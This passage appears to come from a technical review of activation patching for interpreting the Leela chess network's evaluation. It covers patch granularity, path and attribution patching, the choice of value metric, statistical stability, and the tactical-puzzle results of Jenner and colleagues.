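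When combining maps from many pairs, it makes more sense to average by each square's role than by its coordinate, because the important square might be h4 in one position and c7 in another. Jenner and colleagues group squares by their role in the solution, such as the altered square or the square where a certain move lands. For the evaluation, useful roles might include each king's square, the squares around it and the square of an attacked piece.

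### Choosing what to patch

A square's token contains everything the network has written there, so patching it shows where information is but not how it got there. Patching smaller parts can help with that, at a higher cost:

| What the patch replaces | Patches per pair | What a large effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One square's token after one layer | 960 | The information is on that square at that depth |
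| One feed-forward output on one square | 960 | The layer computes something important there from what the square already holds |
| One head's output on all squares | 360 | The head moves important information between squares |
| One head's output on one square | 23,040 | The head delivers important information to that square |
| One attention weight | 1,474,560 | One square draws something important from another |

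Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching whole tokens first and moving to smaller parts only where that has an effect. In Leela, the attention heads are probably a better second step than the feed-forward layers, which are unusually small. These layers have 1,024 internal units, where a typical transformer of this width would have about 3,000, so the network relies heavily on attention.

Patching a head is different from ablating it, which removes everything the head contributes. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) ablates each head in turn by subtracting its output, then measures how much the scores of moves such as knight forks change. If a head tracks the stage of the game, ablating it could change the evaluation a great deal even though the head has nothing to do with the missing pawn. Patching would barely change that head's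 output, since the stage of the game is the same in both positions.

Jenner and colleagues also ablated single attention weights, setting them to zero rather than to their values in the corrupted run. Their results for weights are therefore not directly comparable with their patching results for squares and heads. If a researcher replaces a weight after the softmax, the 64 weights also no longer add up to one unless the researcher rescales the others.

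After finding some important squares or heads, a researcher can test whether any others matter. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest noising everything outside the proposed set at once, over a wide range of inputs. If the tokens on g1 and f2 after layer 8 carry all the information about the king's shelter, noising the other 62 squares should barely change the evaluation.

### Patching a single path

Ordinary patching changes every later component that reads the patched one. Suppose patching head A changes the evaluation, and so does patching a later head B. A may affect the value head only through B, or it may affect the value head directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the effect. Ordinary patching does not distinguish these cases.

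Path patching separates them by letting the change reach only one target. To test the direct path from A to the value head, a researcher replaces A's output and holds every later head and feed-forward layer at its clean output, so the change travels only along the residual stream. If the evaluation still changes, a direct path exists. In Leela, the researcher must also choose whether the normalisations along the way respond to the patch or stay at their clean scale, and should report that choice.

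The closest example in a board game comes from Leela Zero, an open-source Go network with 40 convolutional blocks. Researchers studied how it judges ladders, long capturing sequences that fail if the defender has a stone in the way. They compared pairs of boards with and without such a stone, measuring the log probability of the move that continues the ladder. Path patching showed that the first ten or so layers had almost no direct effect on that move, but the first five had a very large indirect effect through later layers. Patching just one of the network's 256 channels in those five layers produced 79.9% of the difference between the boards, and the next most important channel produced 15.7%. Leela Zero apparently computes whether the ladder works in its early layers and stores the result mainly in one channel, which a map of direct effects alone would have missed.

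### Patching features

A token of 768 numbers can encode many facts at once, such as a missing pawn, a pin and the stage of the game. A sparse dictionary is a trained model that rewrites each token as a sum of features, only a few of which are active for that token. A researcher could use one to patch the feature for a pin and leave the rest of the token unchanged.

Lin and colleagues decomposed BT4 in this way and tested their features by steering, which means setting a feature to a chosen strength instead of copying its strength from another position. Monroe and colleagues trained a dictionary with 8,192 features on Maia-3. They can attribute each activation of a feature to a particular square, so a patch could be limited to one feature on one square.

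*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) presents a feature patch for language models that play tic-tac-toe from a written description of the position. The algorithm takes two boards that differ on one square, copies a chosen group of features from the model's run on the first board into its run on the second, and checks whether the model switches to the best move for the first board.

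The published algorithm passes on only the vector that the dictionary rebuilds, and work on Leela should avoid this. Dictionaries never rebuild a vector perfectly, so the run changes even when no feature is swapped, and the self-copy test fails. The usual remedy is to add back whatever the dictionary missed.

The paper's main patching result comes from replacing whole activation vectors rather than individual features. Nagar and Tan built 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the square of one opposing piece. They replaced the model's activation vector with the one from the other board at the point in the text where the model gives its answer. Patching after layer 25 of 28 made the model play the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch. When the vector came from an unrelated board, the model played that board's best move in only 12 cases, so the patch was doing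 more than disrupting the model. Patching at layers 13, 17 or 21 changed nothing.

This is good evidence that patching can transfer the effect of a small change to a board, but it doesn't show which features carry that effect. Patching may have failed at earlier layers because information about the board had not yet reached the answer position. Leela's value head reads all 64 squares, so it has no single answer position.

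### How smolgen complicates attention

In most transformers, a patched token can influence another token only if some attention head attends to the patched one. Leela has another route because smolgen adds attention scores that depend on the whole board. A patch on e2 can therefore shift any of the 64 × 64 × 24 = 98,304 added scores in the next layer.

A large effect from patching e2 therefore doesn't prove that any square received information from e2, because the patch may have changed how other squares exchange information with each other. This can happen even if no square attends to e2, so checking which squares attend to e2 won't show whether it did.

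Researchers could measure how much of the effect comes from changed attention by freezing the attention weights. They would patch e2 as before but force every later head to use its weights from the clean run. Any remaining effect must have travelled as content through existing connections. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) freezes attention this way in whole-state patches and finds that 0.90 of the effect remains. The remaining share could well be lower in Leela because of smolgen. Researchers could isolate smolgen's part by freezing only its scores and letting the heads' ordinary comparison of tokens respond to the patch.

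Smolgen doesn't necessarily dominate every head. L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12) often draws on the square where the player's second move will land, and Jenner and colleagues found that the ordinary comparison was enough to pick out that square.

### Estimating patches from gradients

At one run per patch, testing all 1.5 million attention weights would take far too long for more than a few positions. Nanda proposed a shortcut in *Attribution Patching*. Instead of making each patch, the researcher estimates its effect from the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when an activation changes slightly:

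estimated effect = ∇V · (h′ − h)

V is the output of interest, such as the win probability, and ∇V is its gradient with respect to the clean token h. The calculation multiplies each of the 768 differences between the two tokens by the matching entry of the gradient and adds the results. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, supplies the gradients for every part of the network. All the estimates for a pair of positions therefore need only two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

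The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from h to h′. Leela's win probability breaks this assumption when it is close to 0% or 100%. For example, if the clean position has a win probability of 99% and a patch lowers the log odds of a win by 5, the true probability falls to 40%, a drop of 59 percentage points. The gradient predicts a drop of only about 5 points, because the curve is nearly flat at 99%. Using log odds for V removes this source of error but not the errors that arise inside the network.

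Estimation errors can be large too. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with real patches in language models. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects across fourteen combinations of model and task. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between estimated and true effects, with an R² of 0.27.

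Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not to the patched component. They write the error as ½ δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where δ = h′ − h and H describes how the gradient changes. Dividing the size of ½ δᵀHδ by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate usually reduces the error. It cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6% on one task, but raised it from 22% to 47% on another, where the two inputs produced very different activations. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error on that second task to 18%.

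A gradient estimate can miss a patch's effect when one square already takes nearly all of a head's attention. Small changes to the scores then have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full patch would redirect the head completely. *AtP* (2024) fixes this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In Leela, a complete fix would also have to recalculate smolgen's scores.

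No one appears to have tested attribution patching on a chess network. The nearest published example is in *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025), which presents a software library for interpretability. Poupart took a chess network with policy and value heads and calculated the gradient of each output with respect to the input board, in a position where Black can force mate in two moves. For the win probability, the gradients were strongly positive for Black's attacking pieces and White's queen, and negative for Black's king and pawn. Poupart attributes the queen's result to a knight being able to capture it. This method uses only one position, so it estimates the effect of slightly strengthening an input that can only be on or off. Poupart considers its predictive power limited.

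For Leela, there is little reason to estimate the effects of the 960 square patches or the 360 head patches, since running them all is feasible. Gradients would be more useful for choosing which of the 1.5 million attention weights to patch. Some real patches should also go to weights with low estimates, to find out how often the gradient misses something important. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) suggests that a small number of real patches might correct much of the error, since four components accounted for 80% of the total error in its test on GPT-2.

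## Measuring how much the value output changed

A patching map needs one number per patch, but the value head outputs three probabilities, so researchers have to choose how to combine them. Different choices can make different squares look important, even when the patched runs are the same.

Let W, D and L be the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for the player to move. Four measures summarise them in one number:

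- win probability, W
- win log odds, log(W/(1−W))
- win minus loss, W − L
- expected score, W + D/2

The effect of a patch is then the value after the patch minus the value before it. A fifth measure is the KL divergence, which is also part of the formula that Jenner's group used to choose pairs. With W′, D′ and L′ for the probabilities after the patch, and natural logarithms throughout,

KL = W·log(W/W′) + D·log(D/D′) + L·log(L/L′)

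Since the three probabilities add up to one, the expected score equals (1 + W − L)/2. A patch that changes the expected score by 0.1 therefore changes win minus loss by 0.2. The two measures rank all patches in the same order, so reporting one is enough.

### Where the measures disagree

The other measures can disagree a great deal, as these made-up examples show:

| Win, draw and loss before → after | Win probability | Win log odds | Expected score | KL divergence |
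|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 → 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.54 | −0.10 | 0.035 |
| 0.990, 0.008, 0.002 → 0.950, 0.040, 0.010 | −0.04 | −1.65 | −0.024 | 0.025 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 → 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | +0.075 | 0.156 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 → 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | −0.30 | −1.79 | 0 | 0.832 |
| 0.001, 0.998, 0.001 → 0.003, 0.996, 0.001 | +0.002 | +1.10 | +0.001 | 0.001 |

The first patch acts on a level position and the second on a winning one. The first has four times the effect of the second when measured by expected score, but the second has three times the effect of the first when measured by win log odds. Log odds stretch the ends of the probability scale, so subtracting 1 from the log odds lowers a win probability of 50% to 27%, but lowers a win probability of 95% only to 87.5%.

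In the third example, most of the losses turn into draws. The player's expected score rises from 0.65 to 0.725, but their win log odds stay the same because they depend only on W. The opponent's win log odds fall by 1.56. A patch that removes the opponent's attack without giving the player one might have this effect, so a study of king safety that used only the player's win log odds could miss it. Expected score changes by the same amount, in opposite directions, for the two players because their scores always add up to one.

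The fourth patch changes the value output from one typical of a sharp position to one typical of a quiet position. The expected score stays at 0.5 because, like the single number that Leela's older networks predicted, it can be the same for both.

Win log odds suit won positions, where the win probability has little room to move. Jenner and colleagues use them for their value-head results, which come from puzzles that the player to move is usually winning. Similarly, the log odds of a loss suit lost positions. In level positions, expected score is easier to interpret and accounts for all three outcomes. It is also better in drawish positions, where log odds can exaggerate tiny changes. In the last example, the win log odds rise by 1.10, but the player still has only a 0.3% chance of winning.

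KL divergence registers every kind of change, which makes it a useful check on the other measures. However, it is never negative, so a patch that helps the player can have the same divergence as one that hurts them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) contrasts it on this point with differences between output scores, which can be positive or negative.

### Dividing by the total effect

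A fall of 0.10 in expected score is most of the story if the two positions in a pair differ by 0.12, but not if they differ by 0.80. The normalised effect takes this into account. If V is any of the first four measures, then for noising

normalised effect = (V_patched − V_clean) / (V_corrupted − V_clean)

A result of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the corrupted position's evaluation. For denoising, the clean and corrupted values swap places.

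Suppose the value is 0.60 for the clean position, 0.20 for the corrupted one and 0.50 after the patch. The patch changes the value by 0.10, which is 25% of the 0.40 difference between the two positions. If the three values are instead 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, the result is 250%. The second patch changes the value half as much as the first, but its score is ten times as high because the clean and corrupted values differ by only 0.02.

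A score above 100% can reflect a real effect rather than an artefact. Removing a pawn might expose the king but also free a bishop, and a patch that transfers only the first effect would lower the evaluation by more than removing the pawn does. A negative score is possible for similar reasons. But when the total difference is small, there is no way to tell such cases from quirks of the network.

Extreme scores occur in practice. Researchers often use the same kind of ratio to measure how much of a model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when they patch everything outside it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 20% and 348% for circuits that handle two kinds of misleading sentence. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found scores in the tens of thousands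 of percent for some individual prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the cause by testing circuits for choosing singular or plural verbs in GPT-2 small, a language model about the size of T82. For one prompt, the circuit's error was about 20 times the total effect, while most prompts with the same sentence pattern had low scores. The worst scores usually came from prompts where the total effect was close to zero. Before normalisation, errors tended to be larger on prompts with a larger total effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extreme scores mostly come from the division and don't show that the circuits failed.

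Researchers can exclude pairs with a small total difference, for instance using the cautious minimum of 0.25 in win minus loss, which is 0.125 in expected score. They should fix the minimum before looking at any patches and use the same pairs for every measure. If each measure had its own cutoff, a cutoff in log odds would keep many won positions that a cutoff in expected score would drop, and the two maps would describe different positions.

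The alternative is to add up the changes from all pairs before dividing:

weighted effect = sum of the changes caused by the patch / sum of the total differences

For the two pairs above, this gives 0.15/0.42, or 36%, while the plain average of 25% and 250% is 137.5%. If the evaluation rises from clean to corrupted in some pairs and falls in others, the researcher first has to reverse the signs in one group, or the changes will cancel when added. Miller and colleagues show that the order of averaging and dividing matters for one of the best-known circuits in GPT-2. Its discoverers averaged first and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's behaviour, but dividing first gives a substantially higher figure.

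The normalised effect still depends on the measure used. If the win probability is 99% in the clean position, 50% in the corrupted one and 95% after the patch, the normalised effect is 8% in probability but 36% in log odds.

### Effects in opposite directions

Suppose patching g7 lowers the expected score by 0.10 in half the pairs and raises it by 0.10 in the other half. The average is zero, so the map shows no effect at g7, even though patching it changes the score in every pair.

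Taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.10, but it makes unimportant squares appear to have an effect. If a square's effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, their average absolute value is about 0.016. Adding more pairs brings the signed average closer to zero but doesn't reduce the average absolute value. *AtP* defines a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect, but it takes absolute values before averaging its gradient estimates, so that positive and negative estimates don't cancel.

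It is often better to count an effect as positive if it moves the evaluation towards that of the corrupted position. The opposite effects on g7 could arise because the corruption hurt the player in half of the pairs and helped in the other half. If so, the average under this sign convention would be 0.10, as it should be. Any cancellation that remains means that the square's effect is sometimes in the opposite direction to the overall change. Reporting the signed average next to the average absolute value shows how often this happens.

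### Combining many positions

An average over positions can also hide how common an effect is. If win log odds fall by 0.3 on average, they could fall by 0.3 in every position, or fall by 3 in one position out of ten and not change in the others. The second pattern would suggest a mechanism that Leela uses only in certain situations. For some of their experiments, Jenner and colleagues therefore sort the puzzles by effect size and plot the effect at every percentile.

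Another common step is to take the largest effect within a group of squares, but this favours larger groups. A king on g1 has five neighbouring squares, and the rest of the board, excluding g1 itself, has 58. If the effects of all 63 squares were drawn at random from the same normal distribution, the largest of the five would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of the 58 about 2.3. The rest of the board would seem to matter more than the king's surroundings only because it has more squares.

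The same bias can make a comparison stricter. In each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues compare the effects of patching three squares of interest with the largest effect from any of the other 61, then average over puzzles. If one of the three still has a larger effect, chance is an unlikely explanation. When groups differ in size, a researcher could compare the king's five neighbours with many random sets of five squares, or patch each group as a whole.

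When squares are grouped by role, such as "the king's square" or "the attacked piece", one square can have two roles. If the attacked piece stands next to the king, for example, its effect counts towards both groups. The simplest check is to repeat the analysis without such positions. Jenner et al. did something similar by reporting separate results for puzzles where the first two moves land on the same square and puzzles where they don't.

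### Zhang and Nanda's comparison of metrics

Most evidence on how much these choices change real patching results comes from language models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared metrics and ways of corrupting the input.

Their first experiment used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted a prompt by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum, or by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the subject. They then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. Their metrics were the probability of the right answer and the logit difference, which is the raw score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.

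They asked whether the effect was concentrated on the last token of the subject, where earlier research had located the recall of facts. The table gives the total effect on the last token divided by the total effect on the middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token looked more than four times as important as the middle ones when the effect was measured by probability and the prompt was corrupted by swapping subjects. The middle tokens looked more important when the metric was logit difference and the corruption was random noise. The type of corruption also changed which layers stood out. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects.

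The second experiment used GPT-2 small and 500 sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found the attention heads involved, including two that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean across heads.

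Measuring by probability revealed only one of the two harmful heads. Corrupting the sentence had already reduced the probability of the right name to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Restoring the missed head lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 required for detection. A stronger corruption, which replaced the names with three unrelated ones, reduced the probability to 0.0005. Neither harmful head was then detectable by probability, but both were by logit difference.

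The same limit applies to Leela. If the win probability in the corrupted position is 2%, no denoising patch can lower it by more than two percentage points, however much the patched square normally hurts the player, whereas win log odds have no lower bound.

Zhang and Nanda also prefer logit difference because it cancels out the effect of heads that raise the scores of all names equally. The nearest equivalent for Leela is the value head's raw score for a win minus its raw score for a loss, which equals log(W/L). This cancels out anything that makes a position more or less drawish for both sides, as in the fourth example in the table of made-up patches. But it is unreliable in dead-drawn positions, where the win and loss probabilities are both tiny and their ratio can triple even when neither has changed meaningfully.

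The experiments also support using minimal pairs instead of random noise. In normal sentences, the heads that copy the right name gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Swapping the names kept the usual attention pattern but exchanged the names' roles. Noise therefore seems to disrupt the mechanism as well as remove the information. A minimal pair is closer to a swap, provided the altered position could plausibly occur in a game.

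The choice of which names to change also affected the results. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name-copying heads, while changing the first two names revealed all three with nearly every method. In chess, removing a pawn and removing the piece that attacks it could likewise reveal different parts of the same mechanism.

Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, and only on language models with up to six billion parameters. Their numbers don't carry over to Leela, but the floor on probabilities does, because no network can output a probability below zero. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend several metrics, including at least one that changes smoothly and is roughly proportional to the raw scores. For Leela's evaluation, either the log odds of a win or log(W/L) would meet that condition.

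### How stable patching results are

More recent research has measured how much patching results change with the choice of inputs or settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched each connection in GPT-2 small and recorded how much the effect varied between inputs. The standard deviation was often about half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when the same effects were estimated from gradients.

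With real patches, this much variation is manageable. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 25 independent pairs reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. However, a map from a single pair may differ considerably from the average map.

The results become much less stable once researchers select a circuit, because small changes in the scores can alter which connections are included. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and found a circuit for each resample. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks.

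The circuit also depended on how they replaced activations and combined the scores. On one task, they found a circuit of 28 connections in a version of Llama 3.2 when they replaced activations with averages and summed the scores over inputs. When they used activations from corrupted inputs instead of averages, the circuit shrank to 16 connections, and the reported overlap implies that all 16 were among the original 28. When they also took the median instead of the sum, the circuit had 10 connections, only three of which were among the 28.

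In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary, varying seven choices at once, including the metric, the type of corruption and the random sample of prompts. All the settings came from published code. Mahale summarised each circuit in a short statement of its size and which layers matter most. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement, and two randomly chosen combinations disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in early layers and the second most common in late layers.

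The choice of metric had the most influence. Using the same metric throughout reduced the disagreement to 59%, while using the same random sample of prompts hardly changed it. Much of the disagreement also came from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, 27% of the pairs still disagreed. The rule for setting circuit size rejected between 0.3% and 78% of the combinations, depending on the metric, so the surviving results overrepresent one metric.

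A full map of Leela should be more stable than these circuits because it includes the results of all 960 patches, each measured directly. Mahale's circuits were selected from 32,491 connections using gradient estimates and a cutoff. But the choice of metric affects a map as much as it affects a circuit, and reporting only the "most important" squares or heads reintroduces a cutoff.

Wu and colleagues found that different sentence patterns for the same task activate different circuits. In GPT-2 small, the patterns for one task fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. A circuit may also reflect accidental features of the dataset, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the data. Feature-based interpretations can be fragile too. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026)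 changed many of the most active features in several language models by replacing one word with a synonym. If Leela handles king safety differently in middlegames and endgames, an average over both may not describe either, so it is worth computing a separate map for each before combining them.

### What to report

A patching study of Leela's evaluation should report the changes in expected score and in win log odds for the same set of pairs. If the two measures lead to different conclusions, the average win, draw and loss probabilities before and after the patch will usually show why. For normalised effects, readers also need the average total difference, the minimum difference the study required and the number of pairs it excluded. The median and the 90th percentile show whether an effect is widespread or limited to a few positions.

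How to calculate the confidence interval depends on where the pairs come from. Jenner and colleagues report two standard errors around the mean, which assumes independent samples. This is reasonable for their data because they use one pair per puzzle. They warn, however, that unknown systematic errors might be much larger than the statistical ones. Assuming independence would be wrong for a study that removes 20 different pieces from each of 100 positions. Pairs from the same position share pawn structure, king positions and much else, so the 2,000 pairs contain less information than 2,000 unrelated pairs.

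If pairs from the same position have a correlation of ρ and each position supplies m pairs, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the pairs were independent. With 20 pairs per position and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7. The 2,000 pairs then give about as much precision as 300 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval is 2.6 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

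A cluster bootstrap takes care of this without an estimate of the correlation:

1. Group all pairs by the game they come from, so that two positions from one game stay together.
2. Draw as many games as the study contains, at random and with replacement, and keep all the pairs from each game drawn.
3. Recalculate the final result from these pairs, including any normalisation.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

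To compare two squares or two layers, the researcher should calculate the difference between their effects within each resample, since both effects come from the same positions. With only a dozen or so games, the confidence interval tends to be too narrow, and adding more pairs from those games won't fix it.

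## Which layers and squares move Leela's evaluation in tactical puzzles

Most of the direct evidence about Leela's evaluation comes from Jenner and colleagues, although they mainly studied how Leela chooses a move. They patched one square or one attention head at a time in about 22,500 puzzles and measured how far the log odds of the best move fell. They then repeated the experiments, measuring the win log odds from the value head instead.

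Each puzzle comes with a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. Each player's move counts separately, so the solver plays the 1st and 3rd moves and the opponent plays the 2nd. A move's target square is where the piece lands. In the knight sacrifice example, the 1st move's target is g6. The 2nd move's target is also g6, because a pawn captures the knight there, and the 3rd's is h4, where the rook gives mate.

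### Puzzles that a weak network can't solve

From an original set of 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept the 22,500 (2.5%) that Leela solves, that the tiny network Little Demon 2 finds hard, and in which the opponent's reply is fairly obvious. They left out puzzles that Leela fails because each puzzle has one right line but many wrong ones, so they wouldn't have known which wrong line to look for.

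Leaving out the easy puzzles made the results much clearer. In the blog post about the paper, Jenner recalls that the first experiments, on ordinary tactical puzzles, gave noisy results and often small effects. Leela could probably solve many of those puzzles by recognising a familiar pattern.

The filter therefore favours positions where the effects are large. Jenner adds that the mechanisms are "much less prevalent in random states", though this is an unmeasured impression. The pattern of effects across layers and squares might be quite different in a quiet middlegame position.

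### Results for the chosen move

Since the policy head scores a move using the squares where it starts and ends, Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, patching h4 in the middle of the network should weaken Leela's preference for the knight move to g6, even though that move doesn't start or end on h4.

The experiments supported the guess. When they patched the 3rd move's target square after layer 10, the correct move's log odds fell by 1.88 on average (give or take 0.04), which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the 1st move's target, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would reduce the probability from 50% to 37%.

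The square that matters most depends on the layer. In the example, patching has the largest effect at the altered square, h6, in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late layers. The averages over all puzzles follow the same order. The architecture explains the early and late effects, but it does not require h4 to matter in the middle layers.

A different method points to similar layers for this puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues switched off all the attention and feed-forward layers after a given depth and read the policy head's output. The knight sacrifice's probability was 3% after layer 7, 16% after layer 10, 35% after layer 11 and 53% after layer 12. In the patching results, the 3rd move's target square is important around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st move's target square matters most after layer 12. This is limited evidence from one puzzle, but the move gains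 probability at about the depth where the information seems to reach its target square.

The 2nd move's target square has no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because a patch that hides the opponent's best reply should not lower Leela's evaluation of the 1st move. The squares where the pieces start also matter less than the squares where they land, and Jenner and colleagues can't confidently explain why.

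### The heads that carry the information

If information about the rook's mate is stored on h4, some part of the network has to move it to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, L12H12 had a much larger average effect on the move than any other head. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one by which the 1st move's target square attends to the 3rd move's target square.

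They then set this single weight to zero. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the log odds fell by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

Other heads seem to help Leela compute what a piece could do after it has moved. Of 360 heads, 22 have attention that follows knight moves, 27 bishop moves and 29 rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped all the rook heads from drawing on its target square, except for the square the rook came from, so that Leela could still process the move itself but not its consequences.

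They ran this test only on puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, so that there was still something to work out after the 3rd move. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other piece types, or blocking a random square, had little effect. Like the test on the single weight, this was an ablation rather than a patch.

As a third kind of evidence, a probe predicted the 3rd move's target square from the tokens after layer 12 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the best probe on a randomly initialised network.

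### The same interventions scored by the value head

The first version of the paper, from June 2024, describes the value head but contains no results for it. Jenner and colleagues added those results in an appendix to the NeurIPS conference version. They used the same puzzles, corrupted positions and interventions as in their other experiments, and changed only the output they measured. The results were similar overall, as they had expected.

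The appendix gives only one of the value results as a number. The rest are in graphs, and the scales of the graphs give a rough idea of the largest effects:

| Intervention | Fall in log odds of the correct move | Fall in win log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the 3rd move's target after layer 10 | 1.88 on average | Graph only |
| Patch the most important other square after layer 10 | 0.55 on average | Graph only |
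| Patch L12H12 | Between 0.4 and 0.5 on average, from the colour scale | 0.49 |
| Patch L14H3 | Smaller than for L12H12 | About 1 on average, from the colour scale |
| Zero one weight in L12H12 | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | Graph only |
| Block the heads that match the 3rd move's piece | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Graph only |

The graph for squares has one line each for the altered square, the 1st move's target, the 3rd move's target and the strongest of the other squares. Its vertical axis is still labeled "correct move", although the appendix specifies win log odds. The axis has marks up to 4, so the largest average effect is probably around 4, which would lower a win probability from 90% to 14%.

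The researchers selected pairs in which the best move changed, which doesn't guarantee that the evaluation changed too. The large average effect of patching shows that the win estimate did differ considerably between the clean and corrupted positions. Near the input, the altered square's line should also be close to the average total difference between the two positions.

However, the appendix doesn't list that total difference or the win, draw and loss probabilities before and after a patch, so readers can't calculate what share of the evaluation passes through the 3rd move's target. There are also no separate value results for puzzles that end in mate or for puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares.

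Late in the network, the value results could have differed substantially from the move results, because only the policy head is built to read the 1st move's target directly. But the only new finding Jenner and colleagues report for the value head concerns an attention head rather than a square. This suggests that the 1st move's target remains important for the evaluation in the late layers. If so, training must have put the information there. A table of effects by layer would show how strong this pattern is.

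### L14H3 and L12H12

The new finding is that head L14H3 is very important for the value output. The colour scale on the chart of head effects reaches about 1, compared with a little over 0.4 on the chart for the chosen move. A fall of 1 in win log odds lowers a 90% win probability to 77%.

The paper's graphs number the layers from 0 to 14, so L14H3 is in the last layer. Only a feed-forward network and the output heads come after it, so no later attention can move its information to another square.

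L14H3 is therefore more likely to collect or distribute an evaluation computed by earlier layers than to find the tactic itself. It might copy a signal, such as one indicating that the position is winning, to many squares, where the value head can use it. This is a guess, since Jenner and colleagues don't report which squares L14H3 attends to.

L12H12 stands out less on the value chart only because L14H3 stretches the scale. Jenner and colleagues give L12H12's effect on the win log odds as 0.49 and consider the head just as important for the value as for the move. A fall of 0.49 takes a win probability from 90% to 85%. They describe this as the effect "when we ablate it", but the chart they are discussing shows patching. The number probably comes from the chart, though anyone reproducing it would need to check the code.

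The effects of L12H12 and L14H3 shouldn't be added together, because L12H12 acts two layers earlier and some of its effect on the evaluation may pass through L14H3. Path patching could measure how much.

### A winning tactic, not material or king safety in general

In the example, the rook on h4 can give mate only if h6 is empty. A pawn there blocks the check, so the knight sacrifice just loses a knight. Adding the pawn changes the material only slightly but removes White's winning combination.

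The value results trace this kind of difference, and the way the pairs were selected makes it hard for them to show anything else. Moving a piece leaves the material unchanged, and adding or removing a pawn changes it by only one pawn. The filter then favours the changes that least affect Little Demon 2, a network that can probably count pieces but can't detect the tactic.

King safety is harder to separate because many of the puzzles end in checkmate, so a patch on h4 may well carry information about an attack on the king. However, a forced mate depends on a few specific moves, while a missing pawn in front of the king is a lasting weakness that the opponent may never exploit. Leela could represent the two in different layers and on different squares.

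Jenner and colleagues also combine the puzzles in a way that hides any special role of the king's square. They track three squares and group all the others together, so the king's square falls into that group unless it is one of the three. For each puzzle, the graph shows only the strongest effect from the group. The line would look the same whether the king's square had the strongest effect in half the puzzles or in none.

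### Different puzzles, different maps

Jenner and colleagues noticed that their results depend on whether the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as it does in 83% of their puzzles. The effects on the chosen move are generally much stronger in those puzzles. For the attention heads, the colour scale in the plots reaches a little over 0.4 when the squares are the same, but only about 0.15 when they differ.

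L12H12 may have another function in the puzzles with different targets. In those puzzles, zeroing the weight between the 3rd and 1st moves' targets has less effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights, while across all puzzles it has more.

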